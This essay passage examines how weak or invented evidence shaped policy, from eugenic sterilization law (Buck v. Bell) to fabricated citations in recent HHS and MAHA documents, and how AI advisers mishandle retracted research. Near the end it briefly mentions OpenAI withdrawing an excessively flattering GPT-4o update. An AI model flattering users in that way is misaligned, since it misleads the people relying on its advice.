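A reference that doesn't exist is easy to catch because it takes no knowledge of the subject. A reporter with no medical training can ask Katherine Keyes whether she wrote a paper attributed to her. A real reference to weak or disputed work passes the same check, and finding the problem takes more time and knowledge.

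| Question about a reference | An example that fails | What a checker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work exist? | The MAHA report's paper by Keyes on anxiety | Search for the title |
| Does it support the sentence? | A study of college students, cited on children's sleep | Open the paper |
| Is the evidence good enough? | Laughlin's comparison of inmates with the whole population | Examine the method |
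| Do other studies disagree? | Fisher's 17%, without Tredgold's 5% | Know or search the rest of the literature |

The MAHA report cited papers that do not exist, but its citations of real papers also had problems. It cited a review of antidepressants as evidence that therapy alone works as well as medication or better. One of the review's statisticians told NOTUS that it did not include therapy. The sleep researcher Mariana Figueiro said that the report gave the wrong journal and age group for her study, and that she could have suggested a more relevant study. NOTUS also reported that the document cites a pesticide paper that critics have called "junk science". A search for missing papers would find only the wrong journal.

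The false references could also hide unsupported claims. Harold Farber, the supposed first author of the asthma paper, had done similar research on one public insurance programme in Texas, with data from 2011 to 2015. He said the MAHA report would have overgeneralised from that research even if it had cited it correctly. An official who replaced the invented title with the real one would have fixed the reference but left the unsupported national claim in place.

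The corrected *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025) still contains a claim of this kind. According to its executive summary, AI-supported phishing campaigns reportedly made up over 80% of social engineering observed worldwide by early 2025. Phishing tricks people into giving away passwords or installing harmful software, usually by email, while social engineering covers every attack that works by deceiving people. The narrower claim in the body of the report is that over 80% of phishing emails identified between September 2024 and February 2025 used AI "to some extent".

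The summary therefore extends a claim about emails to all social engineering, and treats any trace of AI in a message as evidence of an AI-supported campaign. The only source for the narrower claim is a report by KnowBe4, a company that sells training against phishing. Its commercial interest doesn't make the figure wrong, but a reader would want to know how the company detected AI and whose emails it examined. The summary gives no footnote, so a reader who stops there sees neither the source nor the narrower wording. The claim remained after two rounds of corrections to the references.

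The public record of false references probably gives a misleading picture of where the danger lies. Journalists can prove in a day that a paper does not exist, and the result makes a good headline. Proving that a real paper is too weak to support the sentence that cites it may take a specialist weeks, and the drafters can always reply that experts disagree.

In 1924, a clerk who looked up every reference in the scientific case for eugenics would have found no fake ones. Dugdale's book on the Jukes, Estabrook's sequel and Goddard's study of the Kallikaks all existed, and Laughlin's tables were in the printed record of Congress.

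## How courts test the science behind a policy

A court can go beyond checking references and make experts answer questions under oath. But American judges rarely investigate science themselves. They rely on each side's lawyers to expose weaknesses in the other side's evidence, and appeal courts mostly work from the evidence presented at trial. A contested claim can therefore pass through several courts without anyone testing it, as happened in Buck v. Bell.

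### A law written for a test case

In *Three Generations, No Imbeciles*, Lombardo (1985) used private letters and hospital board minutes to show that three friends were behind both Virginia's sterilization law and the lawsuit over it. Albert Priddy ran the Virginia Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded, a state institution. Aubrey Strode, a lawyer and former state senator, wrote the law and defended it in court. Irving Whitehead, a former director of the Colony, represented the woman Priddy wanted to sterilize.

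Priddy had begun sterilizing patients in 1916, relying on a vague law that let him give them whatever "moral, medical and surgical treatment" he and his board thought proper. He sterilized Willie Mallory and her daughter Jessie, whom the authorities in Richmond had committed to the Colony. Mallory testified that the doctor who examined her asked whether she could tell if bread had salt in it and whether she knew how to tie her shoes. He said he couldn't "get that woman in", and a probation officer suggested writing that she was "unable to control her nerves".

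Mallory sued Priddy for $5,000. Priddy claimed that the operation had been medically necessary, and the jury believed him, but the judge reportedly warned him to stop operating until the law changed. Priddy then had a sterilization bill introduced, but it got only one vote. He succeeded in 1924, during a state budget crisis, when the governor and the hospital board saw sterilization as a way to send patients home from crowded institutions. Only two legislators voted against Strode's bill.

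Lombardo concludes that money did more than eugenic theory to get the law passed, and that Priddy cared more about punishing what he considered immorality than about heredity. The theory still mattered because it gave the state a reason it could defend in court. The law allowed sterilization only if a patient was, "by the laws of heredity", the probable parent of "socially inadequate offspring". Strode took the term "social inadequacy" from Harry Laughlin's model law.

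### The decisions Strode had read

Strode also knew why earlier laws had failed. Courts in New Jersey (1913), Michigan (1918), New York (1918) and Indiana (1921) had struck down sterilization laws. The first three objected mainly that the laws covered only people in institutions. This violated equal protection, the rule that a state must treat people in similar situations alike. If a condition was hereditary, a patient in an asylum was no more likely to pass it on than someone with the same condition living at home, and probably had less opportunity to.

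Indiana's court objected that the state's experts could order an operation on a prisoner who had no chance to question them, call other experts or dispute that he belonged to the class of people the law described. This violated due process, the right to a fair procedure before the state takes away someone's liberty.

A New York case came closest to testing the science itself in court. Frank Osborn, an inmate of a state asylum, challenged a plan to sterilize him, and lawyers cross-examined the eugenic experts. Cross-examination can show how much of an expert's opinion rests on assumption rather than evidence. The judge ruled for Osborn, and an appeal court upheld the decision the same year. But the judge struck down the law on equal protection grounds, so the decision did not establish that the experts were wrong about heredity.

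The basis for these rulings matters because a legislature can fix a bad procedure without improving the science. Michigan passed a redrafted law in 1923, and its highest court upheld most of it two years later. Strode's law required the Colony to notify the patient, appoint a guardian and hold a hearing with the patient present, and let the patient appeal to the courts. In September 1924, he told the Colony's board that he considered the risk of losing on procedure negligible. His main worry was equal protection, because his law also covered only people in institutions.

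Priddy already had 18 patients ready for sterilization. Strode advised the board to wait until Virginia's highest court, and possibly the US Supreme Court, had ruled on the law. The board chose Carrie Buck, an 18-year-old from Charlottesville, for the test case.

### The trial of Carrie Buck

The law gave Buck a guardian, Robert Shelton, and the board told him to hire "some competent lawyer". He hired Whitehead, who had grown up on the farm next to Strode's. As a director of the Colony, Whitehead had approved the sterilization of more than two dozen women. The Colony had named a building after him two months before Buck arrived. Six days before the trial, Strode recommended Whitehead for a government job.

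Strode called 11 witnesses on 18 November 1924. Seven had never met Buck or would not give an opinion about her mental condition. He also submitted a written deposition from Laughlin, who had never examined her. Laughlin took his facts from a letter by Priddy, who wrote that the Bucks belonged to the "shiftless, ignorant, and worthless class of anti-social whites of the South". Priddy's opinion therefore reached the judge twice, in his own testimony and as the basis for Laughlin's scientific conclusion.

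Arthur Estabrook of the Eugenics Record Office had at least done a field study of the family, and he testified about it. He knew Strode, one of the lawyers, through Strode's wife, who had studied under him. Estabrook and the other witnesses described relatives as "peculiar" or slow, and Strode offered this as evidence of heredity, though poverty and little schooling could have had the same effect.

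Whitehead called no witnesses. He could have produced Buck's school records, which showed that she had reached the sixth grade and that a teacher had called her work and conduct "very good". He could also have questioned her foster parents, who had asked the authorities to commit her when she became pregnant. They told the commitment hearing that they had noticed her peculiarities since birth, though she came to live with them only when she was three or four. Buck later said that their nephew had raped her, and Lombardo argues that they sent her away to protect the family's reputation.

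Whitehead could have challenged the theory of heredity too. David Heron, Reginald Punnett and Herbert Jennings had published work he could have used, and Jennings taught in Baltimore, where Whitehead had taken a job in 1917, but the judge heard from none of the three scientists.

In February 1925 Whitehead told the state hospital board, which was paying for the other side, that the county court had upheld the law, though the court did not formally rule until April. That December he and Strode appeared together before the Colony's directors and told them the case was in "admirable shape" to go to the Supreme Court. Incompetence alone does not explain this conduct, which Lombardo calls collusion. Whitehead's motive is an inference, but he was plainly not representing his client when he told her opponents how well the case was going for them.

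A better defence might have saved Buck without stopping the law. If her school records had convinced the judge that she was not "feeble-minded", Priddy could have picked another of his 18 patients. A challenge to the evidence for heredity would have been harder for the state to avoid, because that evidence applied to all of them.

### "Three generations of imbeciles"

The Supreme Court upheld the law by eight votes to one in May 1927. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough", referring to Carrie Buck, her mother Emma and her baby Vivian. Even the state's own witnesses had not claimed this. Priddy had testified that Carrie had a mental age of nine and Emma one of nearly eight, which made both of them "morons", a category above "imbecile", on the intelligence scale that Virginia used.

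The evidence about Vivian was even weaker. When she was seven months old, a social worker testified that she was "not quite normal". Vivian later did well at school and once made the honor roll, before dying of an infectious disease at eight. Holmes had treated one witness's impression of an infant as a diagnosis, and then as proof of heredity. He could have found the mistake about Carrie and Emma in the trial record, but Whitehead had given him no reason to check it.

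Three courts had now ruled for the state, but they had all relied on the same unchallenged evidence from one trial, so their agreement was weaker support for the science than it seemed. Holmes compared compulsory sterilization to compulsory vaccination, an analogy that Laughlin had proposed in a book and Strode had used in his argument. Holmes answered the equal protection objection by reasoning that sterilized patients could go home and make room for others, so the law would eventually reach more of the people it was meant for.

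Whitehead first challenged the eugenic theory after he had lost. After public protests, he asked the Supreme Court to rehear the case because medical and sociological authorities across the country denied that sterilization had the claimed benefits. The court refused, and the Colony sterilized Buck on 19 October 1927.

About 20 states passed sterilization laws in the ten years after the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's, and most modelled theirs closely on it. Once it was upheld, other legislatures could copy it without having to show that its account of heredity was true. Virginia sterilized more than 8,300 people between 1927 and 1972.

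### What Skinner v. Oklahoma left standing

The Supreme Court returned to sterilization in 1942. An Oklahoma law allowed the state to sterilize people convicted of three serious crimes, but exempted certain offences, including embezzlement. Jack Skinner had one conviction for stealing chickens and two for armed robbery. At his hearing, the jury could consider only whether he counted as a habitual criminal and whether the operation would harm his general health, not whether he was likely to pass on a tendency to crime.

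All the justices voted to stop the sterilization. Justice William Douglas, writing for the court, pointed out that a man who stole from a stranger three times could be sterilized, but a clerk who embezzled the same amounts could not. Oklahoma had not tried to show that the thief's tendencies were hereditary and the clerk's were not. Douglas called having children a basic right and said that courts must examine such distinctions strictly.

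The judges didn't need to know genetics to assess this argument. They only had to compare two parts of the law and ask whether the state's theory could explain the difference. Courts are well placed to find this kind of inconsistency, but looking for it may not help when a law applies a false theory consistently. Chief Justice Harlan Stone would have ruled for Skinner because Skinner had no hearing on heredity, but Stone still accepted that science had found some forms of mental deficiency to be inheritable.

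The court did not overrule Buck v. Bell. States could no longer sterilize thieves while exempting embezzlers, as Oklahoma had, but they went on sterilizing people in institutions. Virginia did not repeal its 1924 law until 1974. When former patients sued the Colony, a federal court declined in 1981 to reconsider whether the law had been constitutional, noting that the Supreme Court had upheld it. The precedent remained binding even though few geneticists would by then have defended the evidence from Buck's trial.

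### Arbitrary-and-capricious review

American courts examine federal agencies more closely than they usually examine legislatures. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a judge can block an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary and capricious", meaning that the agency has not given a reasoned explanation that fits the evidence before it. An agency fails this test if it:

- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider
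- ignored an important part of the problem
- gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence
- reached a conclusion too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion

The judge cannot choose a better policy for the agency. The agency must defend its decision with the reasons it gave at the time, and its lawyers cannot add new ones later. This makes the test useful against laundering, because an agency that wrote its conclusion first and looked for evidence afterwards may have left too little in the record to explain that conclusion.

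Congress required the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to spend three-quarters of the grant money in its teenage pregnancy prevention programme on methods "proven effective through rigorous evaluation". In June 2026 HHS issued new grant notices that required recipients to include abstinence education and "body literacy", which the notices defined as understanding how a healthy body works. Three days later HHS cancelled nearly all the existing grants.

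Hennepin County in Minnesota, King County in Washington, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and the sex education advocacy group SIECUS sued in July. Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided on 19 August that they were likely to win. According to the court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), HHS had used vague terms, failed to explain why it was abandoning its earlier approach and required methods for which it had little or no evidence. In its own notice, the department acknowledged a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide".

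The notices cited seven articles in their discussion of body literacy. In a sworn declaration for the plaintiffs, Kate Talmor reported that five could not be found as cited. Two appeared to be invented, and the other three resembled articles in different journals. The plaintiffs had checked the references and filed the results with their request for an injunction, so the judge did not have to discover this himself.

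Cooper called such errors "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He did not find that HHS had used AI, and he did not need to, because an invented study is equally poor evidence whether a person or an AI invented it. Some press coverage was less careful. The headline of Vohnoutka (2026), *Community Health Grants Spared For Now After Judge Finds HHS Used Fake Sources*, presents the fake sources as a finding, although the studies were said only to "appear" to be nonexistent.

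Cooper discussed the references in only one paragraph of an 11-page analysis of the department's reasoning. If the department had corrected all seven, it still would not have explained why every recipient had to teach body literacy, or how a recipient could replicate a proven programme if none existed. A strength of arbitrary-and-capricious review is that judges examine whether the evidence supports the decision as well as whether the sources exist.

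### Another one-sided record

The two cases had opposite results, but in both of them one side left most of the other's evidence unanswered.

| | Buck v. Bell | Hennepin County v. HHS |
|---|---|---|
| Who opposed the policy | A lawyer with close ties to the state's side | Local governments and advocacy groups with their own lawyers |
| Evidence against its science | None at the trial | Sworn statements and a check of seven citations |
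| Evidence that went largely unanswered | The state's | The plaintiffs' |
| Result | The Supreme Court upheld the law | A judge suspended the policy until a final ruling |

The government told Cooper that a full discussion of the merits was impossible in an emergency hearing and offered little evidence of its own, so he relied heavily on the plaintiffs' statements. For example, he cited a declaration from SIECUS that abstinence-only education was ineffective and harmful. SIECUS campaigns for a different kind of sex education, so a reader would normally want to see the underlying studies before accepting its summary.

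Cooper was more cautious than Holmes. He limited the claim about abstinence-only education to its general effect and noted that the early evidence did not show whether the claim held for particular ages or communities. He also warned that he might change his conclusions after seeing the full record.

Cooper was less careful about the old programme. He wrote that it "seems to be working" because teenage pregnancy had fallen sharply since it began in 2010. But contraception, schooling or social habits may have changed at the same time, so the fall does not show that the programme caused it. The opinion also cites a drop of about two-thirds in the teenage birth rate over two decades, which includes several years before the programme existed. NPR's *Congress passed $100 million for teen pregnancy prevention* (2026) notes that President Trump's budget request calls the programme ineffective, so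 its success is in dispute. Cooper's decision did not depend on whether the programme worked, but lawyers could easily quote his remark in a later brief as a court's finding that it does.

### What the ruling did not restore

*Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) barred HHS from carrying out the new policy until a final ruling. Cooper did not restore the cancelled grants, which were worth nearly $70 million according to South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (2026). A separate court hears many contract claims against the federal government, and judges disagree about whether grants like these count as contracts. Cooper thought he might have the power to restore them, but was not sure enough to order it so early in the case. SIECUS had a better argument on this point because it had no grant agreement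 with the government, but it had not shown the irreparable harm that an emergency order requires.

The ruling stopped the new criteria but did not get the money to anyone. In late September NPR reported that HHS had spent about $500,000 of the $101 million Congress had provided for the year. About 50 organisations had lost their grants, including one that taught sex education in 21 counties of Montana. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Minn. county alleges federal administration illegally awarded teen pregnancy prevention funds*, reported on 22 October that Hennepin County had accused the government of illegally awarding programme funds to a contractor linked to Trump.

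HHS had already lost a similar case in October 2025, when another judge struck down an earlier version of its policy because the department had not explained it properly. The June 2026 notices brought back several of the same requirements. An agency that loses on its reasoning can try again with better reasoning, as Strode did after other states lost on procedure. This is proper if the agency reconsiders the evidence, but it could also keep its conclusion and ask an AI adviser to write a more convincing explanation. The new references might all be real, and the judge would have to defer to the agency on any question where experts reasonably disagree.

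Eugenics might well have passed such a test in the early 1920s. An agency could have cited the studies by Goddard, Estabrook and Laughlin and explained how sterilization followed from them. It would have risked failing only if someone had submitted the work of Heron, Punnett and Jennings and the agency had not answered it. When agencies make formal regulations, they must usually invite public comments and respond to the important ones, so critics can submit such work. Virginia's legislature and Congress had no such duty, and arbitrary-and-capricious review still does not apply to them.

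### A rule for machine-generated evidence

American courts have a separate test for expert witnesses. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge must decide whether an expert's testimony would help the court, rests on enough facts, and applies reliable methods reliably. The rule is written for human witnesses, so a party that submits a program's output without an expert may avoid the test.

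In August 2025, the federal judiciary proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. It would apply the standards of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The public could comment until 16 February 2026. The rule also needs approval from two judicial committees, then the Judicial Conference, and then the Supreme Court, after which Congress can still block it. Even if it passes every stage, it would not take effect before December 2027 on the normal timetable.

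The rule would help if, for instance, a company submitted an AI summary of 40 studies as evidence that its product was safe. The company would have to show that the system had enough information and had weighed the studies reliably. That could be difficult, because the developer may not disclose how the system works and the same question may produce a different summary the next day.

The new rule would probably not have applied to the references in the HHS notices. Judges who review an agency's decision normally look at the material the agency relied on, and do not decide item by item whether a jury could hear it. A party could also avoid the rule by hiring an expert to present the AI system's conclusions. Rule 702 would then apply to the expert, but someone would still have to ask where those conclusions came from. Buck's lawyer did not object to Laughlin's deposition, even though it openly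 quoted Priddy's letter.

### When both sides use similar AI tools

Someone in Carrie Buck's position today might have an honest lawyer who uses the same kind of AI system as the state. Suppose the lawyer's tool would catch 90% of the faults in the state's evidence if it shared no blind spots with the state's tool. If a shared blind spot covers half of the faults, the lawyer's tool can catch only 90% of the other half, or 45% overall. Shared blind spots are likely because Kim and colleagues found that language models often make the same mistakes, even when the models come from different companies.

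A lawyer can catch an invented article by searching for it without a model, but weak evidence is harder to catch. If both sides' models rate a study highly because of its design, neither may flag that the researchers diagnosed people they had never met. If both search the same databases, both may miss a critic who published in an obscure journal or only wrote letters. The two sides would then disagree about the policy but agree about the facts. Courts normally treat agreed facts as settled, so the judge would give the shared mistake less attention than any disputed point.

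Judges and their staff may use the same tools too. In letters made public in October 2025, two federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, acknowledged that their staff had used AI to draft rulings that contained serious errors. Both judges had withdrawn the rulings after lawyers pointed out the mistakes. If the lawyers and the judge all ask similar systems to check a study, the same error may lead each system to report that the study is sound.

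AI tools could still make court cases fairer. Most people who challenge a government policy can't afford a team of experts, but a model could suggest questions to ask a study's author. Their lawyer could then take those questions to a human specialist or to the original data, either of which could reveal errors the model missed. In Buck's case, some of the most useful evidence was in a Charlottesville school register, which a lawyer would have had to request.

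## Which checks on eugenic science worked, and how late

Outside the courts, the most effective checks on eugenics stopped proposals before they became law, as Pennsylvania's governor did in 1905 and the British Parliament did in 1931. Scientists and their institutions did not formally correct the evidence until the 1930s. By 1931, according to Ludmerer, 30 American states had already passed sterilization laws.

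### A veto in Pennsylvania

On 30 March 1905, Governor Samuel Pennypacker of Pennsylvania vetoed "An Act for the prevention of idiocy". The bill would have let doctors at institutions for mentally disabled children perform whatever operation they thought "safest and most effective" for preventing procreation. Pennypacker pointed out in his veto message that the safest and most effective method would be to cut off the inmates' heads. Teaching American History reprints the message as *Veto of Pennsylvania Eugenics Law*.

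His main objection was ethical. Parents had sent their children to these institutions for training, and the state proposed to experiment on them for society's benefit without the consent of the children or their parents. He wrote that scientists "sometimes need to be restrained", because specialists can lose sight of principles outside their own field.

Pennypacker also questioned whether the plan would work. Many causes of the condition were unknown, and nurses already kept the inmates apart. One institution had recorded only three births in ten years, so sterilizing everyone there could have prevented at most three cases in that time. The argument required no knowledge of genetics, only an estimate of how many births the operation could prevent, but it is weaker for patients who later went home.

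Other states also stopped such proposals. In 1913 Oregon's voters rejected sterilization in a referendum, and Nebraska's governor vetoed a bill, calling it "only an experiment" that suited a pagan age better than a Christian one. Harry Laughlin drew on such defeats in a 1922 book of laws, vetoes and court cases, which reprinted Pennypacker's message. He meant the book to help legislators write bills that governors would sign and judges would uphold.

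### Britain's refusal

Britain never legalised eugenic sterilization. On 21 July 1931 Archibald Church, a Labour member of Parliament, asked the House of Commons for permission to introduce the Eugenics Society's bill on voluntary sterilization. The bill required the consent of the patient, a relative or guardian, the board that supervised mental institutions, and a judicial authority such as a bench of magistrates. But Church said he considered the bill "merely a first step" towards compulsory sterilization, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament.

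The society had already dropped Ronald Fisher's claim of a 17% reduction in one generation. Church instead told members that studies from various countries put the inherited share of mental deficiency at 45 to 80%. Even a correct figure of 80% would not have shown how many cases sterilization could prevent, because healthy carriers could still pass on a recessive gene.

Hyacinth Morgan, a doctor and fellow Labour member, called the bill "anti-working class legislation". He argued that better diagnosis explained the apparent rise in mental deficiency, and that poverty, infection and poor nutrition caused much of it. He also said that a child of ten could not consent to lifelong sterilization, and that no expert had recommended sterilizing Europe's royal families, some of whose members carried haemophilia.

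Some of his biology was no better than Church's. He gave enormous odds against any particular combination of germ cells, as if this made it unlikely that a child would inherit a defect. But a parent with one copy of a defective gene passes it on about half the time, however many germ cells there are.

After these two speeches, the House refused permission by 167 votes to 89. Aylward and McGuire count 130 Labour members among the 167 opponents, or 78%.

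The Eugenics Society then lobbied the Ministry of Health for an expert inquiry. *Eugenic Ideas, Political Interests, and Policy Variance* (Hansen and King, 2001) describes how Laurence Brock, a senior civil servant who supported eugenics, helped set up a committee in 1932 and became its chairman. Its members included Fisher and Alfred Tredgold, the psychiatrist who had called the 17% figure absurd. The committee held 36 meetings, heard 60 witnesses and unanimously recommended voluntary sterilization in its 1934 report.

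Many professional bodies agreed. *Mental Welfare*, the journal of the Central Association for Mental Welfare, listed the Royal College of Physicians and the Magistrates' Association among the sympathisers. In May 1935 a deputation from local authorities, mental hospitals and a pro-sterilization committee gave the health minister, Hilton Young, a draft bill. Young replied that further progress depended on assuring the public that the law would not offend "the conscience of any substantial section of the nation". He added that Parliament had no time for the bill anyway. The government never introduced one.

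### Doubt, conscience or law

Hansen and King attribute the British refusal mainly to the labour movement and the Catholic Church. Labour mostly opposed sterilization, and the Conservatives risked losing working-class voters if they supported it. Germany's compulsory law, in force from January 1934, later helped discredit the campaign, but it came too late to explain the 1931 vote, and British eugenicists at first cited it with approval.

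Hart and Carr, in *Sterilization and the British Conservative party*, put more of the blame on the Eugenics Society. They argue that it was so unwilling to alienate Labour that it failed to connect sterilization to issues Conservative members cared about, such as the economic depression. Both explanations could be right, because the Society could have faced strong opposition and also campaigned badly.

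Scientific doubt probably mattered less. Doctors had forced the society to abandon its most persuasive statistic, and Morgan used some scientific arguments in the House. But the government refused the policy even though an expert committee had recommended it in the Brock report and leading professional bodies supported it. If doubt about the science had been the main obstacle, the report should have helped to remove it.

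In the United States, several courts struck down early sterilization laws on legal grounds, but legislators learned to write new laws that avoided the courts' objections. The requirement of consent was harder to meet. Pennypacker and Morgan both argued that the people facing the operation could not consent to it, which would have been true even if the eugenicists had been right about heredity.

This kind of opposition protected people without testing the science. A member who thought sterilization immoral would vote against it whether the evidence was good or bad. But many contested claims offend nobody's conscience. If an AI adviser exaggerates the evidence for school phone bans, no church or trade union is likely to object, so only someone who examines the studies can find the mistake.

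### Three corrections in the 1930s

Carl Brigham later corrected his own work. In *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923), he used army test scores to rank "Nordic" immigrants above those from eastern and southern Europe. Immigrants who had lived in the United States longer also scored higher, according to Nautilus' *The Creator of the SAT Was an Infamous Eugenicist*. Brigham concluded that earlier arrivals came from better stock, but a simpler explanation was that people did better on American tests after years of living in America. To separate the two explanations, he needed to compare national groups that had been in the country equally long, and to allow for schooling and language.

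Critics soon attacked the book. Horace Mann Bond, director of education at Langston University, warned in a 1924 review that intelligence tests were becoming material for propaganda, according to Facing History & Ourselves' *Challenging Racist Assumptions*. In an article quoted in JTA's *Digest of Public Opinion on Jewish Matters*, the anthropologist Franz Boas later challenged Brigham's claim that Italians who had come 20 years earlier were much superior to recent arrivals.

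Brigham disowned the book in 1930. Gunnar Myrdal's *An American Dilemma* calls him "an outstanding psychologist who has since repudiated his book". Researchers rarely withdraw a well-known conclusion so openly. But the 1924 Immigration Act was already six years old, and its permanent quotas had taken effect in 1929. Congress had barely mentioned intelligence tests in the floor debate, so most of the case for the quotas didn't depend on Brigham.

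The Carnegie Institution was slower to act on its own findings. In 1935 it convened a panel that concluded its eugenics research lacked scientific merit, according to Isaacs, who does not name the members. In *L.C. Dunn letter to President Merriam*, the geneticist L. C. Dunn gave the institution's president, John Merriam, a more polite assessment. Dunn called the ERO's archives pioneering but wrote that they were the only unique part of the laboratory. He added that newer methods could produce much more accurate records and that scientists elsewhere could do much the same research.

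Laughlin nevertheless stayed in charge for more than four years. The institution renamed the ERO the Genetics Record Office on 1 July 1939 and closed it on 31 December, according to DNALC's *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office*, held in the Cold Spring Harbor archives. The institution ended its remaining eugenics research by 1944. Closing the office stopped new work there but had no legal effect on the states. The records had also relied since the office's founding on untrained observers' opinions of people they barely knew, a basic fault the institution could have looked for before taking the office over.

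The American Neurological Association published the most detailed correction in 1936. Its committee members were Abraham Myerson, James Ayer, Tracy Putnam, Clyde Keeler and Leo Alexander (Wortis, 1937, *Eugenical Sterilization*). The committee found that existing sterilization laws were "based more upon a desire to elevate the human race than upon proven facts" (quoted in Time, *Sterilization Flayed*).

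The committee first examined the claim that mental disease was increasing. Stix (1937), reviewing the report, explains that the population was aging, city families found it harder to care for sick relatives at home, and more hospital places were available. The rate at each age had hardly changed in 20 years.

An ageing population alone can create an apparent epidemic of mental illness. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people under 65 has a mental illness, and 10 in 1,000 older people do. If the share of people over 65 rises from 4% to 6%, the overall rate rises by 13%, from 1.36 to 1.54 per 1,000, although nobody's risk at a given age has changed. Laughlin's asylum figures, which ignored age, had a related fault.

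The committee also found that schizophrenia, manic depression and epilepsy occurred too rarely within families to follow Mendel's rules. "Feeble-mindedness" seemed more hereditary, but environment might still matter a great deal. The members saw no scientific basis for sterilizing people for immorality or bad character, and concluded that there was "no new social or biological emergency".

Yet they did not reject sterilization altogether. They recommended that it be voluntary, that any law also cover people outside state institutions, and that expert boards select the cases. Their list of conditions to consider began with Huntington's disease, which is clearly hereditary, but also included schizophrenia, manic depression and epilepsy. Both sides of the sterilization debate could therefore quote them, supporters for the list and opponents for the finding that the last three conditions did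 not follow Mendel's rules.

### Laws that outlived their evidence

The table compares the dates of these corrections with the end of the laws that the evidence had supported. The criticisms in the second column are early examples and may not be the first.

| Evidence | Criticism in print | Correction | End of the law | Years from criticism to correction | Years from correction to end of law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
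| ERO studies of mental defect | 1913, Heron | 1935, Carnegie panel | 1974, Virginia's sterilization law | 22 | 39 |
| Simple inheritance of mental disorders | 1913, Heron | 1936, Neurological Association | 1974, Virginia's sterilization law | 23 | 38 |
| Intelligence tests of immigrant groups | 1924, Bond | 1930, Brigham | 1965, national immigration quotas | 6 | 35 |

In each case the law lasted for decades after the correction, but the delay before the correction may have done more harm. If the Carnegie Institution had reviewed the ERO's records within ten years of Heron's criticism, it would have reached its verdict before Virginia passed its law. Blocking a bill only requires that the legislature do nothing, which is easier than winning a majority to repeal an existing law.

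No American legislature had to show that the evidence for its sterilization law still held. Buck v. Bell also gave the laws what Cohen, in *Imbeciles*, calls "a constitutional blessing". Laughlin announced that the ruling had ended the experimental period of eugenic sterilization. Neither the Carnegie panel nor the neurologists could overturn the ruling.

Repeal also had to happen state by state. The people most at risk lived in institutions and had little political influence, while hospital managers still wanted to free up beds. According to Teaching American History, sterilizations increased after eugenics lost popularity and continued until the 1960s. North Carolina's programme lasted until 1977.

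Supporters of a policy can also replace a discredited reason with a new one. After the defeat of 1931, the Eugenics Society stopped promising to reduce mental deficiency and argued that poor people deserved the same access to sterilization as rich people. Some of the demand was real, as Aylward and McGuire found 47 enquiries about sterilization in the society's files from 1930 to 1936, nine of them from people who considered themselves disabled and did not want to pass on a condition. The new argument was better, but it supported letting individuals choose sterilization, not a programme to reduce mental deficiency in the population.

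### Retracted papers in AI answers

Journals can now retract a paper, or formally withdraw it, for serious error or misconduct, but a language model may still treat it as sound. Library Learning Space's *Study finds the chatbot doesn’t acknowledge concerns with problematic studies* (2025) describes a test of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had raised other concerns about validity. Researchers had the model assess the quality of each paper 30 times, and none of its 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction.

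The model gave 190 of the papers, or 88%, ratings such as "world leading" and "internationally excellent", according to Horizons, a Swiss research magazine. The researchers also tested the model on individual statements from the papers that other scientists had disproved long ago. It labelled them true in well over half of cases.

Asking a chatbot to look for retractions doesn't solve the problem. Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications that included the 50 most cited retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that the chatbots could not reliably identify the retracted papers and gave different results for the same prompt. An official who asked only once would not have noticed the inconsistency. A simple program that looks up each paper in a database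 of retractions is better suited because it doesn't rely on a model's memory.

GPT-4o mini is an old model by late 2026. Newer systems that search as they answer may do much better, depending partly on where they look for the correction.

### Correcting a database and correcting a model

When a journal retracts a paper, a database's operator can mark the paper's record, and an AI adviser can then exclude the paper from its next search. This works only if the operator marks the record and the adviser checks for the mark in an up-to-date copy of the database.

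A developer trains a model by adjusting billions of numbers to fit a huge collection of text. What the model learns from one paper is spread across many of those numbers, so it has no separate record of the paper to mark as retracted. The developer can train the model further or replace it, but can't simply delete the paper from it. The training text may include the original paper and hundreds of articles that cite it, while the retraction may appear only in a short notice.

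Model release schedules add another delay. Suppose a developer stops collecting text in January, releases the model in July and replaces it the following July. If a journal retracts a paper in February, a department that uses this model without a search tool may have to wait 17 months for a version whose training data could include the retraction. Even that version may not have learned it well.

A corrected database can still contain claims from a bad study. Suppose 200 articles cite a retracted paper, and 190 never mention the retraction. If the database marks only the original, an adviser can exclude that paper and still find 190 articles that repeat its claim. The adviser would have to trace their citations back to the retracted paper and check whether they had any other evidence.

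Some scientific work is corrected without being retracted. Brigham disowned his 1923 book in 1930, but copies printed in 1923 don't include that correction, and a database of retracted articles may not list the book. The Carnegie panel and the neurologists likewise issued new judgements without withdrawing the older studies. To find such corrections, an AI adviser would need to search for what the author and later reviewers wrote about the work, as well as check whether a journal had retracted it.

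### One update for every copy

AI advisers are easier to correct than printed books. The Carnegie Institution could close the ERO, but it couldn't correct the textbooks and family studies already in libraries. A company that runs an AI adviser as an online service can exclude retracted papers from its search, and the change will apply to the next question from every office using the service. OpenAI withdrew its excessively flattering GPT-4o update within days, while the Carnegie Institution took more than four years to close the ERO after its own panel had rejected the office's research.

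The same central control can spread a mistake just as quickly, as it did with Grok's "white genocide" answers. A central update won't reach a model that a department runs on its own computers unless someone there installs it. It also won't change a brief that an official saved last year, or a regulation that relied on that brief.

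## Safeguards for AI advice on contested science

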